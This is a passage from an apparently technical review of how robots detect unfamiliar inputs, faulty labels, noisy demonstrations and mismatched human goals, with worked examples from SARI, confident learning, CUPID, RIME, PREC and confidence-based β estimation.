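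Jonnavittula and colleagues compared the discriminator with a confidence measure that runs the policy repeatedly with random parts switched off and checks whether the outputs agree. In one test, a simulated user lifted a glass, a task the robot had already seen five times. The confidence measure reacted to small deviations, so the robot rarely helped, while the discriminator's confidence stayed high throughout. SARI also made smaller errors than an ensemble-based system as the robot learned up to 20 goals. That result is weaker evidence about the discriminator, because the two systems also recognised tasks in different ways.

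Ten people, 22 years old on average, then used SARI on a real arm. After they had repeated a task that was new to the robot, opening a drawer, six times, they spent significantly less of their time steering than they did without help. In an example with an older method, which was limited to two goals, the robot mistook the drawer for a notepad next to it and kept pulling towards the notepad until the arm got stuck. The participants, young people from a university, differ greatly from the method's intended users, whose commands may be less steady.

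SARI has most trouble when a new goal is close to an old one. Jonnavittula and colleagues worked out a limit on the average final error for an idealised arm that moves along a line. Let d be the distance between the two goals, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be the amount of noise in the user's old and new commands. The average weight is

w̄ = exp(−d² / 2(σ₁² + σ₂²)) / √(2π(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

and the limit on the error is w̄ · d · σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²). If w̄ exceeds the highest weight the designer allows, the limit is that highest weight times d.

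With both noise levels at 0.1, as in one of their simulations, and the weight allowed to reach 1, a new goal 40 cm from the old one gives an error limit of 1 cm. At 30 cm the limit is about 4.5 cm, and at 15 cm it is the full 15 cm, so it no longer rules out the arm ending up at the old goal. Errors in the simulation were smaller than these limits, but small changes in the goal are still a concern because they are hard to detect. If a resident starts hanging her cups on a hook 15 cm from the usual one, she gives nearly the same commands as before, so they look familiar. Capping the weight at 0.5 would halve the limit to 7.5 cm, but she would get less help with everything else.

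### Muscle signals

A myoelectric prosthesis moves in response to electrical activity in the user's muscles, which electrodes on the skin pick up. A classifier typically matches each pattern of activity to a gesture, such as closing the hand. If it has only four gestures, it will output one of the four even when the user is scratching an itch, so it needs a way to reject patterns that match none of them.

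Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Open-Set Myoelectric Gesture Recognition via Dual-Perspective Inconsistency Learning*, note that researchers have rarely studied how to reject unknown gestures while still recognising known ones. They found that predictions from two perspectives on the signal are inconsistent in a distinctive way when the gesture is unknown, and they train their model to increase the difference between the perspectives. The method resembles ensemble disagreement, except that they build the disagreement in. *Robustness-enhanced Myoelectric Control with GAN-based Open-set Recognition* (2024) addresses the same general problem with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial examples and another is trained to detect them.

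A pattern can also look unknown because the electrodes have moved. For example, eight electrodes in a ring around the forearm might read (9, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 5) when the user closes the hand. If the ring turns by one position, the same gesture reads (5, 9, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2). The distance between the two lists is about 7.7. If ordinary repetitions differ by 3 or 4, a distance score will flag the familiar gesture as unknown.

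Fatigue also changes the signal, but usually more gradually. The prosthesis should ignore an unknown gesture, recalibrate after the electrode ring turns and adjust slowly to a tired muscle, but all three can produce the same score. The pattern of alarms over time is more informative than a single alarm. For example, if every gesture starts to score high right after the user puts the prosthesis on, the electrodes have probably moved.

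Bhagat Smith and Adams (2024) report in *Workload Estimation for Unknown Tasks* that a robot's estimates of how hard a teammate is working, based on wearable sensors, differ between people doing the same task and between days for the same person. Muscle signals probably vary in a similar way, so designers would do well to test a detector over several days and fittings of the prosthesis.

### Reworded instructions

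Spoken and written instructions can vary the most, because people can ask for the same thing in many ways. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on reworded instructions ranged from 51% to 82% across current robot models, a much wider range than on the original wording.

A small loss doesn't always mean a model understands the new wording. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested three VLAs on a set of object-handling tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark widely used in this research. The table shows how often each model completed the task with the correct instruction and with a wrong one, and how much a rewording changed its success.

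| Model | Correct instruction | Wrong instruction | Change after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 87.6% | 1.2% | −15.6 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 96.4% | −1.6 points |
| π0.5 | 98.0% | 32.0% | +1.0 point |

Rewording barely affects OpenVLA-OFT because, on these tasks, it barely uses the instruction and mostly responds to the scene. Only π0.5 both depends on the instruction and handles new wording, since its one-point gain is well within chance. In further tests on OpenVLA, swapping single words lowered its score by about 15 points, typing errors by 29 and restructured sentences by 48, so an average over all rewordings hides large differences between them.

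Other work suggests that many models rely mostly on the camera images. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without the instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found models whose outputs stayed the same when the instruction was gibberish. One likely reason is repetitive training data. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

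Models that do use the instruction can interpret it correctly and still fail at the task. In *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026), a robot model given an instruction with a synonym still went for the right object but completed the task less often.

A detector that scores only the words would treat all these models alike. It would flag "the stove needs to be on now" if every training instruction was worded "turn on the stove". That flag would be a useful warning for OpenVLA, would probably be a false alarm for π0.5, and would hardly matter for OpenVLA-OFT.

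In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a general AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, instead of a score to monitor the robot and check its instruction against the user's request. They tested this mainly on world action models, which predict how a scene will unfold and turn the prediction into motion. In simulation, Fast-WAM completed 51% of reworded requests, rising to 73% when Claude translated indirect requests into plain commands and corrected the robot's movements. The corrections alone raised success to 57%, so most of the gain came from the translation. A second model, Cosmos Policy, improved from 76% to 90% without extra training.

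The robot stands still during each check, which takes about eight seconds. The AI model also sometimes reported a fault when nothing was wrong with the robot's movements or instructions, and these false alarms lowered Fast-WAM's success rate from 96% to 89%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when a user changes her mind after the robot has started. Giving Fast-WAM the new instruction worked in only 7% of trials, because the robot had never learned to start from halfway through another task. When the robot first retraced its movements and then followed the new instruction, it succeeded in 91% of trials.

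### Infeasible instructions and false premises

Some instructions use familiar words but don't fit the kitchen. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) alters LIBERO instructions in four ways to test whether robots notice. Kitchen equivalents would be an instruction that contradicts itself, a request for a red mug when there isn't one, a reference to the cup left of the kettle when the cup is on the right, and an order to put the table in the cup. The benchmark tests eight VLAs on 1,413 such instructions.

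Most of the models often carried on with the original task even when the instruction was impossible. π0.5 completed it in 94.5% of runs with a valid instruction and in 77.2% with an impossible one. OpenVLA's rate fell much further, from 78.7% to 22.5%. On average, the eight models still completed the original task in 70% of runs when the instruction contradicted itself, 64% when an object was missing, 51% when a location was wrong and 47% when the action was physically impossible.

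A robot that fails at an impossible task may have attempted it rather than refused it. Hou and colleagues looked at runs in which a model failed with the altered instruction but had succeeded with the valid one. In these runs, the arm usually started normally and went wrong later. On average, it still covered 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the original object, depending on the model, and its movements were only 13% to 37% smaller.

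Prompting the models to check the instruction first didn't reliably help. None of the eight models improved on all four measures of how the arm moved. With the extra prompt, π0-FAST completed the original task 21 points less often after an impossible instruction, but its success with valid instructions fell by 39 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted the model in general rather than helped it recognize impossible instructions.

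Hou and colleagues' measures count continuing as the wrong response, which is too strict for some mistaken household requests. If a resident asks for the red mug and the only mug is blue, she may be happy to get the blue one. Continuing is harder to defend when an order contradicts itself, because the robot cannot know which half she meant.

An unfamiliarity score based only on the words cannot catch a request for an object that isn't there, since "bring the red mug" may appear word for word in the training data. The robot has to compare the instruction with the scene, and one look may not be enough. *VLN-NF* (2026) gives robots navigation instructions that name missing objects. The robot has to search to establish that an object is missing, and when the researchers simply added "not found" to its possible actions, it could give up too early. Hou and colleagues also mention earlier work that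 trained a VLA to detect a false premise and reply with a clarification or correction, which seems more useful in a kitchen than not replying.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

All five scores measure some kind of unfamiliarity, and developers often use them to predict error, though on real robots they do so only moderately well. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested whether such scores could predict the failures of π0.5. It used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.64 on tasks from the training data and 0.61 on new ones, and a nearest-neighbour score reached 0.54 and 0.70 respectively.

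Many of the mistakes are false alarms. *PREFAIL* (2026) reports that existing methods of this kind tend to declare a failure early in a run. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), a score based on distance from clusters of training observations labelled most runs as failures. That paper's method, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the observation is unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain about what to do next. This should prevent many false alarms when a resident wears a new jumper, because the jumper doesn't make the policy uncertain about how to lift a cup.

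Scoring unfamiliarity does not catch errors that look familiar. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the user wants the milk but the robot hears "cream cheese". The instruction is ordinary, the cream cheese is in its usual place, and the robot fetched it many times in training. Neither of FIPER's conditions for an alarm would be likely to hold, so the robot would probably deliver the wrong item. Zhang and colleagues' AI model could catch the mistake only because it had the user's real request to compare with the instruction. A robot without that record would have to wait for the user to object.

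## Finding unusual labels in demonstrations, preferences and names

An error can also get into the robot's training data when the input looks familiar. Suppose a resident shows the kitchen arm an ordinary mug in good light and types "bowl". The picture correctly gets a low unfamiliarity score, and the arm stores the wrong name with it. To catch this, the arm has to check whether the answer fits the situation. It can do this overnight, when it has all its other stored answers for comparison and nobody is waiting for the arm.

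### Checking names with confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a way to find wrong labels with any classifier that outputs a probability for each name:

1. Divide the labelled pictures into, say, five parts. Train the classifier on four parts, let it predict the fifth, and repeat until every picture has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. A model that had trained on the wrong label might simply have memorised it.
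2. Set a threshold for each name. The threshold for "mug" is the average probability of "mug" over all the pictures that people labelled "mug".
3. For each picture, find the names whose probability reaches their own threshold and take the most probable of them. If it differs from the stored label, flag the label.
4. Remove the flagged pictures and retrain, with extra weight for kinds of object that lost many pictures.

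Suppose the picture labelled "bowl" gets a probability of 0.90 for "mug" and 0.05 for "bowl". The threshold for "mug" is 0.80, the average probability of "mug" among pictures with that label, so 0.90 passes. If the threshold for "bowl" is 0.70, then 0.05 falls short, and the method flags the picture as a probable "mug". Another picture labelled "bowl" gets 0.75 for "mug" and 0.20 for "bowl". "Mug" is still likelier, but 0.75 is below 0.80, so the method leaves the label alone. Separate thresholds help because a classifier may be more confident about some names than others. If its probabilities for "mug" were generally too high, the threshold for "mug" would be higher too.

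Now suppose the label was deliberate. The family eats soup from that wide mug and has always called it the bowl. The classifier still outputs 0.90 and 0.05, and the method still flags the label, because the calculation doesn't include who gave it or why. Northcutt and colleagues assume that every item has one true label, and that the chance of a particular mistake depends only on what the item is. The first assumption is false if one resident says "bowl" and another says "mug".

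Repeating a label can stop the flags whether or not the label is right. If the family labels 40 pictures of the mug "bowl", the classifier learns the name and the flags stop. They would also stop if a resident made the same mistake 40 times, perhaps because the tablet kept suggesting her last entry. The method measures how well a label agrees with similar labels, which is only indirect evidence that it is right.

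The problem also occurs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles carried the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so whether these are errors depends on how specific the names should be. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the errors that confident learning flagged did not match the ones that people recognised. When one of the resident's labels is flagged, the kitchen arm should check with her rather than delete it. The arm should also record who gave each name, because otherwise it cannot learn that "Tom" is one person's word for glue.

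### Scoring demonstrations

Many different paths can be right in a demonstration, so there is no short list of possible answers to check it against. Researchers instead score each demonstration, discard the lowest-scoring ones and train a new policy on the rest, a process they call curation. The score may measure how predictable the actions are, how much the demonstration resembles the robot's own successes, or how it affects the trained policy.

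DemInf, from Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, scores predictability. It estimates the mutual information between situations S and actions A,

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. The value is high when actions vary a lot across the dataset but are easy to predict once the situation is known. Without the first term, a robot that always did the same thing would get a perfect score.

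Suppose half the household's cups are blue and half are white. Everyone puts the white cups on the right and nine in ten blue cups on the left. A demonstration contributes log₂(P(a | s) / P(a)) bits, where s is the cup's color and a is the side it is placed on. A blue cup placed on the left contributes log₂(0.9 / 0.45) = 1 bit, and one placed on the right contributes log₂(0.1 / 0.55), or about −2.5 bits. A filter would discard the demonstration of a blue cup placed on the right first, whether it was a slip or one resident's deliberate choice.

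Real movements are too complex for such exact probabilities, so DemInf compresses situations and actions into short lists of numbers. It then estimates the values from distances between neighbouring examples and averages them over each demonstration. Filtering improved policies by 5–10% on RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark with demonstrations from people of different skill. On the real task of putting a pen in a cup, with 60 demonstrations, training on all of them worked slightly better than training on the half that DemInf scored highest. Hejna and colleagues warn that the score can favour long pauses, because a robot standing still is very predictable.

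*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) presents Demo-SCORE, which uses the robot's own attempts to decide which demonstrations to discard. The researchers train a policy on all the demonstrations and let it attempt the task at several stages of training. They then train a small classifier to tell the arm positions in successful attempts from those in failed ones, and keep the version of the classifier that works best on attempts from a later stage. They average its predicted probability of success over each demonstration and discard demonstrations whose average is below a threshold. In one test, this removed demonstrations that picked up a strawberry from above instead of from the side. People had succeeded with both approaches, but the robot often failed when it reached from above.

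*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the policy's success would change if a demonstration counted slightly more in training. The robot first attempts the task, 25 times in the real-world tests. For every action in these attempts, the method uses the network's gradients to estimate how much each demonstration made that action more likely. It adds up these influences within each attempt, counts the total as positive if the attempt succeeded and negative if it failed, and averages across attempts. For example, a demonstration with total influences of 0.4 and 0.2 on two successes and 0.5 and 0.3 on two failures scores (0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.3) / 4 = −0.05, so removing it should help a little.

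In one of Agia and colleagues' tests, a robot had to pull a book off a shelf, using a different motion if another book lay on top. Most of the horizontal pulls in the data had a white background, so the policy tended to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, and the upper book fell. CUPID removed many of those demonstrations. Demo-SCORE apparently linked the failures to the stacked book, which appeared in them but had not caused the wrong choice.

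The table shows success rates before and after curation. The last two rows come from *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested its own version of CUPID in simulation on 300 demonstrations by six people of varying skill.

| Source | Method and task | All demonstrations | After curation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Demo-SCORE, square peg (simulated) | 79.9% | 94.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Demo-SCORE, filling a cup with jellybeans | 0% | 20% |
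| Agia and colleagues | CUPID, bookshelf | 44% | 84% |
| Agia and colleagues | CUPID, tucking away a bin | 0% | 84–88% |
| Xu and colleagues | CUPID, square peg, three quarters kept | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | CUPID, square peg, one quarter kept | 79.7% | 62.8% |

Xu and colleagues compared several curation methods, and none did significantly better than training on all the demonstrations, though the results don't rule out a gain of a few percentage points. With one quarter of the data, CUPID did no better than a random quarter (62.5%). Keeping the shortest three quarters of the demonstrations gave 79.5% success, compared with 80.5% without curation, when the researchers tested the final checkpoints with 200 trials and a new random seed. The same policies had earlier scored 86.7% with curation and 76.7% without, but those figures came from the best checkpoint of each training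 run, with 50 trials per checkpoint.

These results can be reconciled because the bookshelf and bin datasets contained a specific flaw that a good method could find, whereas Xu and colleagues' data contained ordinary differences in skill. On the same square-peg data, Agia and colleagues themselves found that removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Residents' everyday demonstrations probably resemble the second kind of data, so curating them is unlikely to help a kitchen arm much unless they contain a specific flaw.

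Newer scores also have problems. *ATHENA* (2026) extends CUPID's approach to fine-tuning a VLA. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports that adding up influences over every step of the successful attempts gives unstable scores. Xu and colleagues also saw instability when they scored the same demonstrations with three separately trained policies, as the rankings correlated at only 0.16 to 0.31. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by the power of their motion signal. Xu and colleagues proved that this score equals the number of time steps multiplied by the sum of the gripper's squared distances from the origin. Shuffling the positions would not change the score, so it cannot measure smoothness. In practice, it ranks demonstrations almost exactly by length.

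Finding bad demonstrations doesn't guarantee a better policy. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) simulated a task of carrying an object to a goal and made the gripper open too early in 40% of the demonstrations. Training on this mixture gave 36.0% success, and training only on the good demonstrations gave 62.7%. A nearest-neighbour score detected the faulty demonstrations with an AUROC of 0.86, but filtering with it raised success only to 48.0%. A score based on agreement with the dataset's overall behaviour had an AUROC of 0.76, and filtering with it gave 37.3% success. Smoothness had an AUROC of 0.24, which is worse than chance, because the faulty demonstrations tended to score higher. The simulator was simple and Bedi trained each policy only three times, so the exact success rates are uncertain.

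### Suspect answers to comparisons

When residents compare two clips of the arm's behaviour, the arm can fit a reward model, a network that scores each moment of a clip. The earlier choice formula, with β = 1, converts the clips' total scores into the probability that a person will choose each clip. The loss for each answer is −ln of the chosen clip's predicted probability, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss. If the totals are 5 and 0, the loss is 0.007 when the person chooses the first clip and 5.0 when they choose the second.

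Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, used high loss to find wrong answers. Neural networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so an answer that still has a high loss is suspect. RIME trusts an answer only if its loss is below

−ln ρ + 0.5ρ + k · s,

where ρ is the highest loss on trusted answers at the last update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and k falls from 3 to 1 so that the filter starts out lenient. With ρ = 0.1, s = 0.5 and k = 1, the threshold is 2.85, and RIME would leave out the answer with a loss of 5.0. Above a second threshold of about 6.9, where the model gave the chosen clip less than one chance in 1,000, RIME reverses the answer and trains on the reversed version.

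In simulation with 30% of the answers flipped at random, RIME succeeded at pressing a button 80% of the time, compared with 22% for the method it builds on. Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Almost 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts, but with RIME the robot still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 comparisons.

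Real labelling mistakes are unlikely to be random flips. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated teachers whose errors depended on what they were comparing, for instance because two clips looked alike. At least one method without a filter beat RIME in 94% of the conditions on a simulated running task, and in 63% and 56% on two walking tasks. Because such errors form patterns, a reward model can learn them, and its loss on them then falls.

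Some of these errors do little damage, though. When a small AI model compared images of a cart balancing a pole, 46% of its answers were wrong, but the cart still learned to keep the pole fairly steady. With the same share of random errors, the cart failed completely. Most of the model's mistakes came from comparing nearly identical images, where the wrong choice hardly matters. An error rate is therefore a poor guide to harm without a measure of how different the options were.

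Errors can also be hard to define. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that people's answers contradicted the reward function in 60% of comparisons in one dataset of a robot hand manipulating a pen, and in 55% in another. The paper treats this as noise in the human labels. But random guessing would contradict the reward half the time, so if the excess is not chance, people were consistently judging something that the reward function left out or scored differently. In that case, filtering out the answers that contradict the function would remove the evidence of what people cared about.

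### Rare strategies and minority preferences

The main objection to filtering is that it removes correct behaviour for being rare. Agia and colleagues' bin task is the clearest test. A robot had to move a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle, and the data contained two demonstrations of sliding the bin for every one of lifting it into place. Before testing, the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, while lifting still worked. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and always failed. DemInf gave the lifting demonstrations low scores because their movements varied more, and the policy trained on its selection still slid the bin.

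CUPID favoured lifting on the same data, so the objection doesn't apply to every filter. But its test runs used the altered bin. If they had used the original bin and sliding had worked, the lifting demonstrations would have had little influence on any success, and CUPID could easily have removed them. Scoring by results protects a rare strategy only if the tests include a situation that needs it. Chen and colleagues accept that Demo-SCORE may narrow the range of situations a policy can handle, and advise against using it for the early, general stage of training.

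Keeping the most varied demonstrations can make a robot perform worse, because clumsy movements are varied too. When Xu and colleagues kept the quarter of demonstrations that added most to one measure of diversity, success on the square-peg task fell to 41.7%, well below the rate for a random quarter. Of the 75 demonstrations selected, 51 came from the least skilled people and only two from the most skilled.

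Preferences are a harder case because there may be no success to measure. If two residents disagree about which cupboard a cup belongs in, test runs can't settle it. Suppose 49 of 50 users want the arm to move fast and one wants it to move slowly. A single reward model fitted to all of them learns to predict "fast" with a probability of 0.98. Each of the 50th user's answers then has a loss of 3.9, above the example threshold of 2.85, so RIME leaves them out. Training on only the majority's answers pushes the predicted probability of "fast" even higher. Once the probability of "slow" falls below 0.001, RIME reverses the 50th user's answers, and the robot trains on the opposite of what she said even though she made no mistakes.

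Cheng and colleagues' simulated experiments could not show this harm, because every teacher in them had the same true preference. For pooled preferences, the objection seems to deserve more weight than the good results on random errors.

### Modelling teachers separately

The best approach is to allow for different preferences among the people who answer. *PrefMoE* (2026) points out that existing methods typically fit one reward model and so assume one set of preferences. It instead combines several reward models to represent different patterns of preference.

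*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* introduces PREC, which sorts users into a small number of groups and learns one reward model for each. PREC first trains an encoder on everyone's clips, without labels, to represent how the robot moves. It then assigns each user to the reward model that best explains all of that user's good-or-bad labels, refits each model mainly on its own group's labels, and repeats these two steps. Other groups' labels keep a small weight so that a model with few users does not become erratic.

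Suppose a resident labels five clips, and each label has a probability of 0.8 under one group's model and 0.4 under another's. All five together then have a probability of 0.8⁵ = 0.33 under the first model and 0.4⁵ = 0.01 under the second. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she belongs to the first is now 97%. After a single odd label, it would be only 67%. PREC can therefore treat an isolated odd answer as probable noise and a consistent set of odd answers as a preference, which a filter that ignores who gave each label cannot do.

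The tests used 30 simulated users, each of whom labelled 50 or 100 clips of walking or running robots. In some tests, 16% or 28% of the labels were corrupted. With three or five groups and uncorrupted labels, PREC did better than both a single pooled model and a separate model for each user, including for the worst-off 30% of users. This largely held with corrupted labels. Separate models did worse because 50 to 100 labels were too few to fit a reliable model for each user.

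These methods need more labels than one household can easily supply. Even the smaller tests used 1,500 labels, each linked to a user. Cheng and colleagues note that an earlier method for diverse preferences needed about 100 times as many labels as their own experiments. A family of three could not form meaningful groups alone, so the arm's manufacturer would have to pool labels from many homes and use each family's answers to match it to the nearest group. PREC has been tested only on simulated users, who differed only in how they weighted three qualities of movement.

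Grouping also reveals little about how reliable each person is. The choice formula represents reliability with β, and the arm could estimate a separate β for each resident. Comparing a resident's answers with the majority's would make an unusual preference look like carelessness. Asking her the same question twice avoids this. If she picks the option she prefers with probability p, her two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², whichever option that is. For options one reward point apart, they agree 61% of the time when β = 1 and 91% when β = 3. About 20 repeated questions would usually be enough to distinguish these two values of β, provided that she doesn't remember her first answers and the questions are about equally hard.

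A resident who answers consistently but fits no group well is the difficult case. PREC would still assign her to the nearest group, and the arm would then act on someone else's preferences. The warning sign is that even the best available model repeatedly gives her answers low probabilities.

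## Testing whether any known goal explains a person's input

A robot that infers what a person wants usually looks for the goal that best fits her input. If she cares about something that none of the robot's known goals covers, one goal will still fit better than the rest, and the robot will adopt it. To avoid this, the robot also has to check how well the best goal fits.

### The noisily rational model

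Many robots use a noisily rational model of people, which assumes that a person's behaviour usually serves her goal but sometimes falls short of it. This is the earlier choice formula with costs in place of rewards. If the resident has goal θ, she chooses behaviour x with probability

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β · cost(x, θ)) / Σ exp(−β · cost(x′, θ)),

where the sum runs over every behaviour x′ she could have chosen. For an arm that moves cups, the cost is a weighted sum of features such as wasted motion, height above the table and closeness to a laptop. θ is the list of weights, so each goal is a different set of weights.

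As before, β sets how reliably she picks the better option. If two options have costs of 0 and 1, she picks the lower-cost one 52% of the time with β = 0.1 and 88% of the time with β = 2.

### Why a missing goal goes unnoticed

Suppose the kitchen arm considers two goals, and the resident can do one of three things.

| Behaviour | Cost under goal 1 | Cost under goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
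| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 |

She does C, which is a poor choice under either goal. With β fixed at 2, a person with goal 1 would do C with probability e⁻⁴ / (1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁴) = 1.8%, and a person with goal 2 would do it with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + 1 + e⁻⁶) = 0.24%. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the arm now assigns goal 1 a probability of 88%, even though a person with that goal would rarely do C.

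The result doesn't reflect how low the probabilities are, because Bayes' rule depends only on their ratio. If she repeats C, the error gets worse, and the arm's probability for goal 1 rises to 98% after the second time and 99.7% after the third. Keeping a probability for every known goal instead of a single best guess doesn't help, because those probabilities always add up to 1.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe how a robot arm can learn the wrong thing from a push. A person pushes the arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her body. The arm has no goal for that, but it does have a feature for its distance from the table, and the push also brings it slightly closer to the table. It therefore learns to carry things lower.

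### Letting β vary

The arm can detect the problem if it estimates β instead of assuming its value. Suppose β may be either 2 or 0.1, and all four combinations of goal and β are equally likely at first. The table shows the probability of C under each combination.

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.8% | 0.24% |
| β = 0.1 | 31.0% | 28.9% |

The four numbers add up to 62.0%, of which the bottom row accounts for 59.9 points. After seeing C, the arm assigns 97% probability to the low β. The probability it assigns to goal 1 is (1.8 + 31.0) / 62.0, or 53%, so it has learned almost nothing about which goal she has. This is right because what she did makes little sense under either goal.

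Here, β is the situational confidence introduced earlier. The arm can also use it to recognise an isolated slip. If the resident had done A four times before she did C, the arm would assign only 38% probability to the low β, and 88% to goal 1.

### Predicting where people walk

This reading of β comes from work on pedestrians. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) wanted a small drone to cross a room without hitting a person walking there. The drone predicted that she would take a direct route to a goal in its model. Researchers had usually read β as a measure of how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues treated it as the drone's confidence in its predictions. If she walks around an obstacle the drone cannot detect, she is acting rationally and the drone's model is wrong.

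Suppose she is 5 m from her goal and takes a step of 1 m. A step straight towards the goal doesn't lengthen her route, while a step to the side lengthens it by about 1.1 m. With β = 10, the model makes the sideways step about 60,000 times less likely than the direct one. With β = 0.05, the sideways step is only 5% less likely. One sideways step is therefore strong evidence for a low β, so the drone spreads its predictions over more of the room and plans a path that leaves her more space.

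The drone tracks about ten values of β and updates their probabilities every time it measures her position. It gives older evidence less weight so its confidence can recover when she becomes predictable again.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the method with two drones whose β stayed at 0.05 or 10:

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three drones did about equally well.
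- When people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance. The other two came closer to the person and also took longer.
- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the drone that estimated β finished several seconds sooner.

The recorded people could not react to the drone, so the tests leave out any effect it would have had on how they walked. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) updates β in much the same way and also adjusts the robot's safety guarantees as its confidence changes. Other researchers have used β in shared autonomy to decide how much control to leave with the user.

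### Demonstrations with a robot arm

A walking person gives the drone a stream of small movements, but a resident may give the kitchen arm only one demonstration. Bobu and colleagues adapted the method to this case in 2020. Their arm keeps a probability for each combination of θ and β and updates every probability after each demonstration.

The researchers first had to make β comparable between goals. Doubling every weight in θ and halving β leaves the formula unchanged, so a low β might only reflect large weights. For example, weights of (0, 2, 0) with β = 1 mean the same as weights of (0, 1, 0) with β = 2. They removed this ambiguity by fixing the length of θ so that the squares of its weights add up to 1.

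Three features with weights of 0, 0.5 or 1 gave 19 distinct goals. Pairing each goal with each of nine values of β between 0.01 and 100 gave 171 combinations to update.

The sum in the formula was harder to compute, because a person could guide the arm along infinitely many paths. Bobu and colleagues drew random goals, computed a good path for each, and summed over the resulting 1,500 paths. They say this has no theoretical justification but works well in practice.

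Twelve people then guided a real robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The arm could represent only the three features described earlier, for efficiency, the table and the laptop. The researchers asked for four kinds of demonstration.

| What people tried to show | Did the arm have this feature? | What the arm inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal with high confidence, for 10 of 12 people |
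| Keep away from the person's body | No | Low confidence in every goal |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | For some people, high confidence in the laptop goal |
| Keep close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 |

The first two results are what the method should produce. Two people brought the cup too close to the laptop, which lowered the arm's confidence when it used all 12 demonstrations together. The most likely β was about 1, compared with 100 for one good demonstration alone, but the arm still identified the right goal.

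The last row shows that confidence can be low even when the person is competent and the arm has the right feature. The arm rated each path by adding up the cup's height along it, with lower totals being better, so the best path went straight down and then along the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seems more natural for a cup of coffee. Their demonstrations looked noisy only because the designers' definition of the feature didn't match how most people move a cup.

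### A faster test for pushes

The arm can work through 171 combinations after a demonstration, but it has to respond to a push while the cup is moving. The method for corrections, which *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* introduced, therefore estimates β without going through the goals at all. It assumes that people don't waste effort:

1. The arm measures the push and works out how it would bend the planned path. It then computes the features of the new path, such as its height above the table.
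2. It finds the weakest push that would have produced the same features.
3. It estimates β from the difference between the two pushes: β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)). Here u is the actual push, u* is the weakest sufficient push, k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ sets how much people mind the effort.
4. It converts β̂ into a probability that the feature explains the push. For this it uses earlier trials in which the researchers knew what people were trying to correct.
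5. It changes the feature's weight as usual, but scales the change down if that probability is low.

To simplify, suppose pushes have two dimensions, λ is 1, and only the downward part of a push affects the cup's height. A resident pushes down with a force of 2 and accidentally pushes sideways with a force of 0.5. The squared force is 4.25. Pushing straight down with a force of 2 would have changed the height just as much with a squared force of 4, so the wasted part is 0.25 and β̂ = 2 / (2 × 0.25) = 4. Another time, she pushes down with a force of 2 and sideways with a force of 5. The wasted part is now 25 and β̂ is 0.04, which suggests that she wasn't trying to change the cup's height.

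People often change several features by accident, so the arm repeats the calculation for each feature. The computation grows in proportion to the number of features, much more slowly than a grid of goals does.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate the effect with an arm that can learn about only one feature, the cup's distance from the table. When a person pushed the cup down, the arm learned the right weight for that feature, whether or not it estimated β. When the person turned the cup upright, an arm with a fixed β wrongly changed the weight, and its path began to oscillate. The arm that estimated β hardly changed the weight and moved smoothly.

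### What the user study found

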